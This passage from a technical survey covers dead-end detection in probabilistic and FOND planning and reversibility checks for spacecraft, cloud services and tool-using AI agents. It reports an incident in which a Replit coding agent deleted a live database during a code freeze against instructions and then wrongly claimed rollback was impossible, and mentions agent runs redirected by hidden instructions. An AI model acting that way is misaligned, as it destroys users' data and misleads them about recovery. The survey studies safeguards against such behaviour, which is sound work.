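The program has to verify each combination because it samples only some of the plans that reach the goal, usually 100 to 200. Deciding whether a combination is a nogood is PSPACE-complete, and the planning graph check misses some genuine nogoods. But it never accepts a false one, so the planner can safely reject every state that contains an accepted nogood.

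SixthSense makes its first attempt after the planner has found ten dead ends. It then halves the number of new dead ends it waits for after each success and doubles it after each failure.

Kolobov and colleagues added SixthSense to a standard solver for probabilistic problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Memory use fell by up to 90 percent on the largest problems, and large problems took 30 to 50 percent less time. Some problems fit into the 2 GB of memory only with SixthSense. On small problems, it saved little time or slowed the solver. Learning almost never took more than 10 percent of the running time, and it took less than 0.5 percent on the largest problems.

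The Drive domain, one of the three sets, is a weak test because a single nogood, "not alive", covers all its hidden dead ends. The other two sets use exploding blocks, where a typical nogood is that block 4 belongs on block 8 but is not there and has been destroyed. SixthSense found most of the common nogoods of this kind, but it missed the rule that a block is stuck if an exploded block lies anywhere above it in the stack. Without variables, this rule splits into many combinations, each too rare to stand out in the training data.

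### Dead ends and the probability of success

Recognising dead ends also helps heuristic search maximise the probability of reaching the goal (MAXPROB). The search usually starts with an optimistic estimate of 1 for every state. Suppose an action leads to a dead end with probability 0.1. If the program recognises the dead end and gives it the value 0, the action's estimated probability of success is at most 0.9. If the program has already found a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95, it can drop the action without exploring the states beyond it.

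The textbook *Planning with MDPs* reported that a shortage of upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal limited heuristic search for plans that maximize that probability. SixthSense provided the only bound known at the time that was better than assigning 1 to every state.

### Dead ends when any risk is too much

FOND planners apply a stricter standard and treat any state without a strong cyclic plan as a dead end, even if the agent could still reach the goal with luck.

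Hofmann and Geffner give an algorithm that finds all of these states in a small task. It starts with an empty set *D* and repeats two steps until *D* stops growing:

1. In every state outside *D*, remove each action that has an outcome in *D*.
2. Add to *D* every state from which the remaining actions offer no path to the goal.

Suppose a car has to drive from P through Q and R to its goal on one-way roads. Each drive may end with a flat tyre, and only Q has a spare. In the first round, the algorithm adds the state "at R with a flat tyre" to *D*. In the second round, it removes the drive from Q to R because that drive may lead to this state. Neither P nor Q then has a path to the goal, so the algorithm adds being at P and being at Q, with or without a flat tyre, to *D*. Being at R with intact tyres is not a dead end, because the next drive reaches the goal even if a tyre goes flat.

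If half of all drives cause a flat tyre, the car at P still has a 50 percent chance of success. SixthSense would not treat P as a dead end, and neither would any test based on the all-outcomes determinization, where the planner can choose the outcome with no flat tyre. SixthSense looks for states where the best chance of success is 0, while this algorithm finds all states where it is below 1.

If Q has a second road that leads to the goal through S, which has a spare, the result changes. A path through S remains after the algorithm removes the drive from Q to R, so P and Q stay out of *D*.

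The algorithm needs the complete state space, and in the worst case each round adds only one state. Hofmann and Geffner use it to label the small tasks their program learns from. Larger tasks need a method that examines only the states a policy may reach.

### Forbidding the step before the dead end

The planner PRP, from Muise, McIlraith and Beck's *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (2012), is such a method. Like FF-Replan, it starts with an ordinary plan that assumes convenient outcomes. But before the agent acts, PRP also goes through the inconvenient outcomes and plans for each. In the example without S, it first plans three drives in a row, then finds that a flat tyre at R leaves the car stuck.

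PRP turns this one failure into a rule in two steps. It first removes variables from the dead-end state one at a time, as long as the delete relaxation still has no plan, to keep only the details needed to prove the dead end. This removes the location of spare tyres elsewhere and leaves "car at R, tyre flat, no spare at R".

It then traces this partial state *p* backwards through every action *a* with an outcome *o* that could produce it. For each variable *v*, the condition before the action is

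- the value that *a* requires, if *a* has a precondition on *v*;
- nothing, if *o* itself gives *v* the value it has in *p*;
- the value of *v* in *p*, otherwise.

For the drive from Q to R that ends with a flat tyre, the condition is "car at Q, tyre intact, no spare at R". PRP stores this condition and the action as a forbidden state-action pair. It then discards its policy and starts again, without using an action in any state that meets a condition stored with that action.

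If forbidden state-action pairs rule out every action in a state, that state is also a dead end, and PRP traces back from it in the same way. This lets PRP find dead ends in the strict FOND sense that the delete relaxation alone cannot detect. Muise and colleagues proved that PRP finds a strong cyclic plan whenever one exists.

The running example is triangle tireworld, where a car must drive from one corner of a triangular road network to another. The direct route may leave the car stranded, while the safe route goes through the third corner and has a spare tyre at every stop. On problems in domains of this kind, PRP had a perfect success rate and FF-Hindsight+, the strongest replanner of the time, did not.

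Marinescu and Coles extended the idea to quantities in *Non-Deterministic Planning with Numeric Uncertainty*. For example, if 12 litres of fuel is not enough for the rest of a trip, neither is any smaller amount, so one condition can cover all these states.

### PR2 and its results

*PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) presents PR2, a successor to PRP that handles dead ends differently. When PR2 finds one, it immediately abandons everything it had built from the preceding state onwards, instead of first completing a policy that it will have to discard. It also checks every direct outcome of a new plan for dead ends before adopting the plan.

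PR2's third change is to add a penalty to the heuristic estimate when the relaxed plan uses an action that may turn out to be forbidden. It does not remove such actions, because they may be allowed by the time the agent needs them, and removing them could make a solvable state look like a dead end.

Muise and colleagues compared five planners on 800 tasks from 18 domains, with limits of one hour and 4 GB per task. They scored each planner by adding up the fraction of tasks it solved in each domain, so the maximum score is 18.

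| Planner | Score |
|---|---|
| PR2 | 17.75 |
| PRP | 13.65 |
| Paladinus | 11.34 |
| MyND | 10.33 |
| FONDSAT | 8.23 |

Most of PR2's lead over PRP comes from a few domains. In one of them, a tyre-changing domain with spikes on the road, PR2 solved all 11 tasks and PRP solved one. Without the new heuristic, PR2's score fell by 2.84, and without the check on direct outcomes it fell by 1.57. Abandoning work early added 0.74 to the score, all of it in a single domain.

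These scores measure how often a planner finds a safe policy when one exists. Muise and colleagues removed ten tasks that had no strong cyclic plan because some of the planners failed on them in unpredictable ways, though PR2 gave the right answer. PRP also had a bug that made it declare three solvable tasks in the Doors domain unsolvable. An agent that relied on this result would have given up on a goal it could have reached safely.

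### When some risk is unavoidable

If the car's only route is P, Q, R, every drive towards R is forbidden and a strict FOND planner finds no solution. But a 50 percent chance of arriving may be better than staying at P. *From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning* (Camacho, Muise and McIlraith, 2016) adapts PRP to such cases with a planner called ProbPRP, which first tries to avoid all dead ends. If it cannot, it takes the best policy found so far and makes a final pass that allows the forbidden pairs, to cover the states where the policy has no action yet. In the best cases, this pass raised the success rate by 30 percent.

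ProbPRP also favors likely outcomes. It gives each outcome with probability *p* a penalty of −log *p*. Adding these penalties corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one most likely to go as intended. In the three largest problems in Boxworld, a delivery domain, this cut the expected number of actions from more than 1,000 to nearly 160.

Given enough time, ProbPRP is guaranteed to find a policy that avoids every dead end if one exists. If none exists, it is not guaranteed to reach the best possible success rate. Camacho and colleagues compared it with the optimum on seven exploding-block problems, with 100 simulated runs each.

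| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 100% | 62% | 61% | 60% | 100% | 98%* | 100%* |
| ProbPRP | 100% | 54% | 60% | 59% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

The figures with an asterisk are the best results of any entrant in the 2008 competition, not computed optima. Value iteration presumably could not handle those two problems, so the fifth problem is the last with an exact comparison. With 100 runs, a success rate near 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain even the gap in the second problem, but not the gap in the sixth.

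More search did not always help. In the four largest problems of the Schedule domain, ProbPRP ran out of time before finishing its main search. When Camacho and colleagues limited this search to five seconds, success rates were considerably higher (72, 72, 85 and 0.6 percent) and the policies were about a tenth of the size. They suspect that an earlier, less developed policy gives the final pass more opportunity to find likely plans.

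### Moving before the search is finished

ProbPRP does all its planning before the agent's first action, but a robot or vehicle may have to choose a move several times a second. Real-time heuristic search explores a limited number of steps ahead, commits to a move towards the most promising state found, and then searches again from the new position. This can lead the agent into a dead end even when the outcome of every action is certain.

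Suppose two-way roads connect A, B and C, and each drive uses one unit of fuel. The truck starts at A with three units and has to bring one package from B to A and another from C to A. It drives to B and loads the first package, which leaves two units. If it then goes to C, it can load the second package and return to A. If it goes straight back to A, the last unit will take it to C but not back. The delete relaxation gives both resulting states an estimate of four actions because it ignores fuel consumption, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer going to C.

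Some real-time methods therefore commit to a move only if it keeps a safe state within reach, meaning a state from which the agent knows it can still reach the goal. The agent divides its time between looking for progress toward the goal and looking for a path to a safe state. Before driving to C, it finds the remaining plan (load, drive, unload, unload), so it commits to the move. It rejects the drive to A because it finds no path to a safe state.

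If the agent starts with a known path to safety and every move preserves one, it never enters a dead end. When time runs out before it has proved any new move safe, it follows the path it already has. It may therefore turn back from harmless moves that a short search failed to prove safe. An agent that keeps retreating never reaches the goal, so avoiding dead ends does not guarantee success.

Reversible actions could provide safe states with little computation, because they never make a reachable goal unreachable. A reversibility checker could classify the actions before the agent starts, so the agent would only need to look them up in a table during execution. In the fuel example, the agent could load and unload freely and would need to search for a path to safety only before driving.

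If actions can have several outcomes, the table would have to count only strongly reversible actions as safe. Undoing an action must also fit within the remaining time and fuel, a condition that could be checked with the cost budgets of Canonaco and colleagues. The argument also holds only if nothing else changes the world in the meantime. A parked truck can normally drive back, but not if someone closes the road while the agent is deciding.

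### What a simulator with correct probabilities leaves out

In the probabilistic experiments, a simulator draws outcomes from the same problem description that the planner reads. A planner's success rate therefore measures how well it uses a correct model, up to sampling error, which is large for rare failures. A policy that fails one time in 50 has a 13 percent chance of completing 100 simulated runs without a failure, and a 55 percent chance of completing the 30 attempts that the competitions allowed without one.

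The exact probabilities are rarely known outside a simulator. Camacho and colleagues tested how much a small change matters by lowering the chance of a flat tyre in triangle tireworld from 50 to 45 percent. The success rate of RFF, an earlier planner, fell to 1 percent or less in problems 4 to 10. In another test, they kept the chance at 50 percent but listed the outcomes in a different order, and RFF was again very sensitive to the change.

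This probably happened because they had set RFF to plan with only the most probable outcome of each action. At 45 percent, a flat tyre is no longer the most probable outcome, so RFF plans without it. At 50 percent the outcomes tie, and the order in which they are listed may decide which one RFF uses. ProbPRP still found strong cyclic plans in both tests, because whether a plan is strong cyclic depends only on which outcomes are possible.

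This does not show how either planner would cope with a wrong model, since both apparently received the changed description. It does suggest that planners that account for every listed outcome are less affected by errors in the probabilities. They still have no protection against outcomes that nobody listed. If the modeller leaves flat tyres out of the file, PR2 will send the car along the direct road, and the car will arrive every time in a simulator that reads the same file.

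## Undo checks in spacecraft, cloud services and tool-using AI agents

In the last section's experiments, the simulator followed the same file that the planner read. No file determines how a working system behaves, so someone has to describe what its commands do, and any check on whether a command can be undone depends on that description. A few groups have written such checks, or rules that rely on them, for spacecraft, cloud services and, more recently, AI agents that use software tools.

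### A rule for spacecraft

*A Reactive Planner for a Model-Based Executive* (Williams and Nayak, 1997) describes an early example, a planner for autonomous spacecraft. A reactive planner chooses its next action within moments instead of working out a complete plan first. According to Daum and colleagues, this one had to ensure that the spacecraft took irreversible actions only to repair failures.

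Such a rule can save time as well as prevent accidents, because planners spend much of their search checking whether one step will spoil a later one. Suppose a spacecraft has a fuel valve that opens and closes only while its electronic driver is on, and the aim is to have the valve open and the driver off. Because the driver doesn't depend on any other component, the planner can settle the valve first and the driver second. The plan is to switch the driver on, open the valve, and switch the driver off. The planner can choose each action by looking at one component at a time. If the aim later changes to a closed valve, the same procedure works whatever state the two components are in.

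Suppose the valve cannot close once it has opened. Opening it may rule out something the spacecraft needs an hour later, so the planner has to look ahead first. Forbidding irreversible actions in normal operation removes this need to look ahead.

Besides reversible actions, the shortcut requires that the dependencies between components form no cycle, as in the causal graphs that TorchLight analyses. A player can undo every turn of a Rubik's Cube, but each turn also moves pieces that were already in place, so solving the cube still takes planning.

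A rule against irreversible actions needs an exception for repairs, which are irreversible almost by definition. Resetting a failed driver makes it work again, and no command makes it fail again, so no sequence of actions leads back to the state before the reset.

Daum and colleagues cite the rule as a reason to study undoability but don't report how well it worked in use. The rule shows that designers of spacecraft control software wanted to separate reversible from irreversible actions, but it doesn't show how accurately a program can do so.

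### An undo button for cloud services

*Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) presents an undo checker for cloud services and reports measurements of it. The team was developing a product on Amazon Web Services, which rents out virtual machines, disks and network addresses, and often wanted its old set-up back after trying something out. Customers can change these resources only through Amazon's commands, so they can't simply copy back a saved version of the whole set-up.

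One could try to undo a series of commands by running the inverse of each in reverse order, a method that database researchers call a saga. Weber and colleagues found that this does not work on Amazon's services. One reason is auto-scaling, in which a rule keeps a certain number of machines running. If an administrator raises the number from two to four, two more machines start. Terminating them does not undo the change, because the rule starts replacements. The administrator has to lower the number back to two first.

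Their program treats undoing as an ordinary planning task:

1. A "checkpoint" command records the state of the resources as PDDL facts.
2. A "rollback" command records the current state and passes both to a planner, with the current state as the initial state and the checkpoint as the goal.
3. The program turns the resulting plan into a script and runs it.

No plan can bring back a deleted disk, so the program intercepts each delete command and only marks the resource as deleted. It deletes the resource when the administrator gives a "commit" command. In one example, the administrator terminates a running machine that has a fixed network address. The planner's undo plan is to remove the deletion mark, start the machine, and reattach the address.

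The practical cases tested needed plans of at most 20 steps. Carrying out a 10-step plan took about 145 seconds, so planning time hardly mattered.

### Checking a command before using it

*Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) added a check that can warn administrators before they run an irreversible command, while they can still avoid losing data. For each command, the program goes through the states in which the command applies, works out every state it may produce, and uses a planner to look for a plan that returns the system to the earlier state. If any of these cases has no such plan, the command is not undoable.

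According to Weber and colleagues, an administrator can run the check once for all states or run it for the current state just before a command. The result for all states stays valid as long as the model does, but the check may report that a command cannot be undone because of a situation that never occurs. Checking only the current state avoids this problem, but the program first has to query the state of the resources, which takes time.

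Applied literally, the check would reject nearly every command. In the model used by Weber and colleagues, deleting a disk can either succeed or fail unrecoverably. If every command could fail this way, every command would be irreversible. Starting a stopped machine does not exactly undo stopping it either, because the machine may come back with a different network address. They therefore run the check on a simplified model that leaves out unrecoverable failures and properties the administrator does not need back, such as creation times, and replaces each deletion with the marking described above.

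No algorithm chooses which properties matter, and the result of the check depends on which ones the administrator left out. *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System* (Wada and Weber, 2016), a patent on the method, gives the example of a terminated machine. The user can launch a new one from the same disk image, so termination is undoable if only the image matters. If the machine's public name matters, termination may not be undoable, because another customer may have taken the name.

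Their model covers 35 commands, and the full check solved 1,330 planning problems in 11 seconds. They also checked routine jobs, such as enlarging a disk or adding a second database server, and confirmed that all could be undone under suitable simplifications.

### How accurate the cloud check was

Daum and colleagues later ran the same tool again and compared it with their own method, which translates the question into contingent planning.

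| Checker | Model as first written | Model with implied preconditions added |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues' tool | about 3 seconds, some false alarms | about 3 seconds, all correct |
| Daum and colleagues' method | 15.3 seconds, all correct | 15.7 seconds, all correct |

(The 3 seconds cover only the planner's running time, and the machines may have differed, which could explain the gap to the 11 seconds reported in 2013.)

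The false alarms came from preconditions that nobody had written down because they follow from others. The command that starts a machine requires it to be stopped, and a stopped machine never has a network address attached. The model did not include this connection, so the tool also tested a stopped machine with an address, found no way back to that state, and declared the start command irreversible. Weber and colleagues proposed that the cloud provider or the administrator add such preconditions by hand. Daum and colleagues' program avoided these false alarms by automatically finding facts that cannot be true together.

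The tool could also make the more dangerous error of approving a command that cannot be undone. To keep the number of states small, it considers only facts that seem relevant to undoing the command and treats all others as false. If one of the ignored facts is actually true, the command may be impossible to undo, and the tool would not detect this. According to the summary of the 2013 paper, commands that pass have "a formal guarantee", but Daum and colleagues point out that this shortcut removes it. The shortcut caused no errors on the 35 commands, but these all came from the domain the tool was built for.

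Giving up the guarantee saved little computation here. After Daum and colleagues removed irrelevant facts, each command had 9.8 left on average and at most 22, compared with an average of 174 in the competition domains. Twenty-two facts have about four million combinations, which a program can check one by one.

Both checkers found one command that cannot be undone, which creates an auto-scaling group. Daum and colleagues' test for rectifiability took 16 to 17 seconds and showed that everything true before the command can be made true again, so the only permanent change is some fact the command adds.

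"Correct" here means correct for the PDDL model. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning*, a later paper by the same group, notes that cloud customers have limited visibility into what they rent and only indirect control over it. The first model also left out what happens inside a machine. A rollback could bring back a server with its disk and address, and the checker would count the state as restored even if a program running on the server had lost its unsaved work.

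### An agent that was wrong about recovery

Cloud administrators can use a checker to find out whether an action can be undone, but users of AI agents have sometimes had to rely on the agent's own answer. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' programs. Lemkin reported publicly that the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

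Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

The wrong message about recovery could have done further harm, since a user who believed it might have given up on the data. The mistake may be easy to make, because no database command brings back a deleted database. The deletion would also have counted as irreversible in a planning model that contained only such commands. The data was recovered from the hosting company's saved copies, so a model would have to include restoring from them. One incident doesn't show how often agents misjudge recovery, but it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own judgment of it.

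### Vetoing tool calls that have no way back

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a program rather than the language model checks each tool call that would change something, and blocks the call unless it finds a sufficiently good way to undo the change. It looks this up in a record that a person wrote in advance, which lists which of five relations apply to each tool and the person's confidence in them, as a weight *w* between 0 and 1.

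| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| inverse | another tool undoes this one | *w* |
| bounded reversibility | undoing works while some condition holds | *w* if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
| compensation | another tool makes up for most of it, with a loss *l* | *w*(1 − *l*) |
| irreversible use | the tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| external side effect | the effect leaves the system | 0 |

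The program goes through the proposed calls from last to first and collects a reverse step for each. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step,

score = min(score of step 1, …, score of step *n*),

and the program blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. A compensation with *w* = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes, while the same compensation with a loss of 0.15 scores 0.765 and fails. Taking the minimum means that one irreversible step is enough for a veto. It also means that ten compensations in a row, each with its own fee, score the same as one.

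Kang and colleagues tested the program on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model handles customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, while another model plays the customer. They tested six agent models in these three domains and attempted 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations with and without the program. Each cell in the table gives the average task reward, from 0 to 1, first without the program and then with it.

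| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

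Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The two strongest agents, in the last two rows, did worse in five of their six combinations. In retail, the program mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because their effects reach outside the shop's system. Customers often ask for these actions, which probably explains most of the losses there. All six agents are also much weaker than the leading models of 2026, and the table gives no reason to expect gains for a stronger one.

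The gains in the airline domain may have little to do with reversibility. Nobody had listed an exact inverse for any airline tool, so when Kang and colleagues restricted the program to exact inverses, it blocked nearly every change. For Qwen3-8B, this restricted version raised reward by 0.087, while the full program raised it by 0.080 in a comparable run. A weak agent presumably makes so many wrong changes that blocking almost all changes helps, whatever the reason for blocking them.

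The experiment also cannot show how much harm the program prevented, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Task reward measures whether the agent completed the customer's request correctly, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless. The researchers did not execute the reverse steps either, so the program may have approved some calls whose reverse steps would have failed.

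### A registry of 536 tools

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) label each tool with one of five "reversibility classes" instead of building reverse sequences. They intend the classes as a shared vocabulary for anyone who gives tools to an agent.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing outside the agent changes | act |
| R1, restorable | the old state is on record, the agent can write it back itself, and no outsider has seen the change | act, then report |
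| R2, compensable | a further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | disclosure, permanent destruction or similar | never act without explicit permission |

A program assigns each call a class, which can depend on the call's arguments. For example, previewing a file edit is R0, but making the edit is not. Unrecognized tools get R4. The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these tools, 333 are in R0 and 115 are in R4.

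Waghmare and Sufi assessed their own registry, which they had drafted with the help of AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only the first nine ratings came from a tool-by-tool discussion. For the other 139, he approved batches that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

The matches are concentrated at the two ends of the scale. Among the rated tools, 58 of the 68 that the registry put in R0 or R4 kept their class, compared with 17 of the 80 in the three classes between. The reviewer kept the restorable label for one of the 31 tools that had it and moved the other 30 to a higher class. The three middle classes make up 82 of the 150 tools in the sample but only 88 of the 536 in the registry, so weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the match rate from 51 to about 74 percent. The match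 rate still measures how far one author and an AI system agreed with an earlier draft, not accuracy.

Another test replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the program would have asked for permission. In 29 runs, a hidden instruction had led the agent to a harmful action that Waghmare and Sufi could identify. Their program would have stopped all 29 to ask, while a simple rule that asks before every change would have stopped 18. In the harmless runs, the program would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. The program would have caught the 11 extra runs only because of a disclosure rule, which treats a visit to a web page as a possible data leak.

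### When undoing erases someone else's work

The paper's recovery tests may be its most useful part, because they carry out the undo and check the result. In one test, an agent edits a file, a colleague then edits it too, and someone undoes the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi tried three methods on four versions of the file.

| Method | Colleague changed another paragraph | Colleague changed the same line |
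|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | erases the colleague's work | erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions | removes only the agent's edit | leaves the file alone |

In all four versions, restoring the saved copy returned the file to exactly its earlier state and destroyed the colleague's work.

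The same thing happened in SQLite, a small database system. An agent created a table, and a colleague added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but also deleted the colleague's row.

Git, which developers use to track versions of their code, produced a different error. The documented way to undo a commit is to move the branch back by one commit. This worked after an ordinary commit, but if a colleague had made a later commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. If the agent's commit had completed a merge, undoing it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The registry had labelled the tool restorable without stating these conditions.

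These results point to a gap in the planning definition of reversibility, which requires only a way back to the earlier state *s*. If a colleague's action *b* follows the agent's action *a*, the system is in the state *b*[*a*[*s*]], and returning to *s* undoes both actions. People usually want *b*[*s*], the state that would exist if only the colleague had acted. A merge is meant to produce this state, which exists only if *b* would have been possible without *a*. In the SQLite test, *b*[*s*] does not exist because nobody can add a row to a table that was never created, so a person has to decide whose work to keep.

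The tests are small, covering six tools in 16 Git and SQLite situations chosen to check particular claims, with two texts for each. They do not show how often an undo fails in practice, and none involved two people writing at the same time.

### Making up for an action instead of undoing it

Many actions an agent takes for a customer have no exact reverse but have an acceptable remedy. *Revisable by Design* by Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sorts tool calls into four classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; reversible ones, such as creating a file; compensable ones, such as booking a ticket that the customer can cancel for a fee; and irreversible ones, such as a settled payment. Sending a correction after a mistaken email also counts as compensation, although the recipient has still read the first message.

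Zhai and colleagues wrote a program to handle users who change their minds while an agent is working. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new wishes, returns to the point just before it, reverses or compensates for the steps after that point, and plans again from there. They tested it with simulated tools, and a language model graded the results from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the program scored 3.07 and threw away an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 3.17 and 11.41 steps for starting again from scratch.

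The test probably overstates how well the method works. Every change of mind contradicted the first compensable step the agent had taken, and in the one run the paper describes in detail, the change seems to have come right after that step. If it had come ten steps later, the program would have had to discard those ten steps as well.

They also prove that no planning algorithm can avoid the cost of a compensable action once the agent has taken it and it conflicts with what the user wants. The proof only applies the definitions, but it leads to the practical advice to change the tools. For example, adding a cancellation command to a service turns an irreversible action into a compensable one. Weber and colleagues did something similar for cloud disks in 2012 by delaying deletion.

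### Writing down the answer or working it out

All of these systems depend on something a person wrote. For the cloud checker, a person described what each command needs and changes, and a planner used that description to work out whether the command could be undone. For POLAR, the reversibility classes and the revision program, a person either judged whether each tool's effects could be undone or wrote the inverse action.

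Hand-written inverses are weakest where undoing one action depends on others. POLAR builds its reverse sequences from the last call to the first, the same order that failed on Amazon's auto-scaling. Terminating a machine undoes launching it, unless a rule replaces every terminated machine. A curator can add a condition for this case, but only after thinking of it. Few people would write the long, branching plan that Daum and colleagues' planner found for reversing the action that switches off a satellite's instrument.

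Labels are quick to write. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, while the cloud model covers 35 commands. Labels can also cover effects that planning benchmarks leave out, such as a stranger reading a message. For a checker to report that sending the message is irreversible, somebody would have to write that effect into the PDDL model as a fact that no action deletes.

Omissions can cause wrong verdicts in both approaches. A PDDL model of Git that left out the record of a merge in progress would produce the same wrong verdict as the registry. Once someone notices the omission, adding the missing fact to the model and rerunning the checker updates the verdict for every command, whereas in a registry a person has to go through the labels to find the ones affected.

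Nobody seems to have run a planning checker on a realistic model of an AI agent's tools. The shopping agent of Canonaco and colleagues is only a small illustration. The closest tested precedent is the cloud model from 2013, since an agent that manages rented servers today would call the same kinds of commands.

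## What a reversibility verdict says about harm

Even if someone writes a planning model of an agent's tools and a checker proves that the agent can undo a certain action, this does not by itself show that the agent may take the action without asking. Morak and colleagues write that reversibility "implies a certain level of safety", because an agent can undo an action that turns out to be undesirable. There are several objections to inferring permission from reversibility, and improving the model would address only some of them.

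### Harm done before the undo

An agent makes a folder of salary records public, notices the mistake an hour later and makes the folder private again. In a model with the facts "folder private" and "folder public", making the folder public and making it private are exact inverses, so sharing the folder counts as reversible under even the narrowest definition. But anyone who copied the records during that hour still has them.

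The fix is the same as for a message that a stranger has read. Sharing the folder also adds a permanent fact, "outsiders may have seen the folder", which makes the action irreversible. This is pessimistic, since perhaps nobody looked, but a safety check should err in that direction.

Lost time is harder to model. If an agent switches off the water pumps in a greenhouse and switches them on again a week later, the pumps are back in their original state but the plants are dead. A clock that only moves forward would record the delay, but it would also make every action irreversible, including loading a package, so the verdict would no longer distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. The modeller has to include the consequence that matters, which here is that plants die without water. Another option is to use the cost budget of Canonaco and colleagues with time as the cost, so that switching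 off the pumps counts as reversible only if the agent can restart them within, for example, two hours. A budget limits how long the harm can last but not how bad it is, and two hours is far too long for a hospital ventilator to be off.

### Useful work that nobody can undo

A robot that may only take reversible actions cannot paint a room, because painting uses up paint and permanently covers the old colour. Weld and Etzioni (1994) write in *The First Law of Robotics*, "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs," and add that the question is how many.

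One reply is to demand reversibility only for a chosen set of facts *P*. An action *a* passes in state *s* if some sequence π satisfies

π[*a*[*s*]] ∩ *P* = *s* ∩ *P*.

For the painting robot, *P* might contain the positions of the furniture and the fact that the vase is whole, but nothing about paint or walls. The robot is then allowed to paint, and to move the sofa because it can push the sofa back, but not to knock over the vase.

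This weaker demand no longer guarantees that a reachable goal stays reachable. If the robot uses its only tin of paint on the hall, it passes the test because *P* does not mention paint, but it can no longer paint the bedroom as instructed. A check over chosen facts therefore needs to be paired with a dead-end check.

The other reply is to accept rectifiable actions. Daum and colleagues describe these as leading back to a state at least as good as the old one, where "good" means good for reaching goals. As with the broken vase earlier, the verdict depends on whether the modeller wrote the harm as an added fact or a deleted one. "Outsiders may have seen the folder" is an added fact, so sharing the folder is rectifiable. A user who relaxes the test from reversible to rectifiable would have to check the whole model for harms written as added facts.

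### Damage that the goal does not mention

Dead-end detection misses damage that lies outside the goal, as the shopping agent showed. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up to tape.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of condition that a user can add to any goal. Both are defined relative to the state when the agent receives its instruction.

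- "Dont-disturb" conditions must hold throughout. If the condition is true of some object at the start, it must still be true of that object after every single action. The agent has to refuse an instruction that it can only carry out by breaking such a condition.
- "Restore" conditions must hold again at the end, as when an agent decompresses files to search them and then compresses them again. If a restore condition conflicts with the instruction, the instruction wins.

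For the disk, the dont-disturb condition is that each file still exists or is on tape. When the planner considers deleting a file, it compares the effects of the deletion with the condition and finds a violation. It can then add a step to back up the file or look for another way to free space. The comparison is quick, since its time grows only with the number of effects times the length of the condition. However, ruling out actions may force the planner to search much deeper, and the search may never stop if no safe plan exists.

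Dont-disturb conditions also cover harm done before an action is undone. A condition that the salary folder stays private forbids sharing it even for a minute, whereas a restore condition, like a reversibility test, only concerns the state the agent eventually returns to.

Dead-end detection becomes useful again with both kinds of condition. Suppose every action that breaks a dont-disturb condition also deletes the fact "conditions kept", no action restores it, and the goal requires that fact. Deleting an unsaved file then leads to a dead end, which the detectors described earlier may find. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues use a similar idea for actions with several possible outcomes. They call the safety condition a shield, and one of their translations blocks all further actions once the agent has violated it.

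Restore conditions rely on reversibility more directly. Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a plan for the instruction and then adds steps that clean up. If the first phase uses an action that makes a mess no other action can remove, the second phase fails, even if a cleaner action would have done the same job. They report that this did not happen in the cases they looked at, partly because, they say, most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. They give no counts to support this. A planner with a table of reversible actions could prefer those in the first phase, which would avoid some of the failures.

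The remaining difficulty is that someone has to think of the conditions. Backing up files before deleting them is an obvious one, but nobody can list everything they would not want destroyed. A reversibility test needs no such list, and it would flag the deletion of a photograph that no condition mentions, as long as the photograph is in the model. (Penalties for making states unreachable and learned reset policies, both from reinforcement learning, pursue a similar aim without a hand-written model.)

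### What the modeller left out

Each reply so far adds something to the model. That helps only if the modeller knows what to add.

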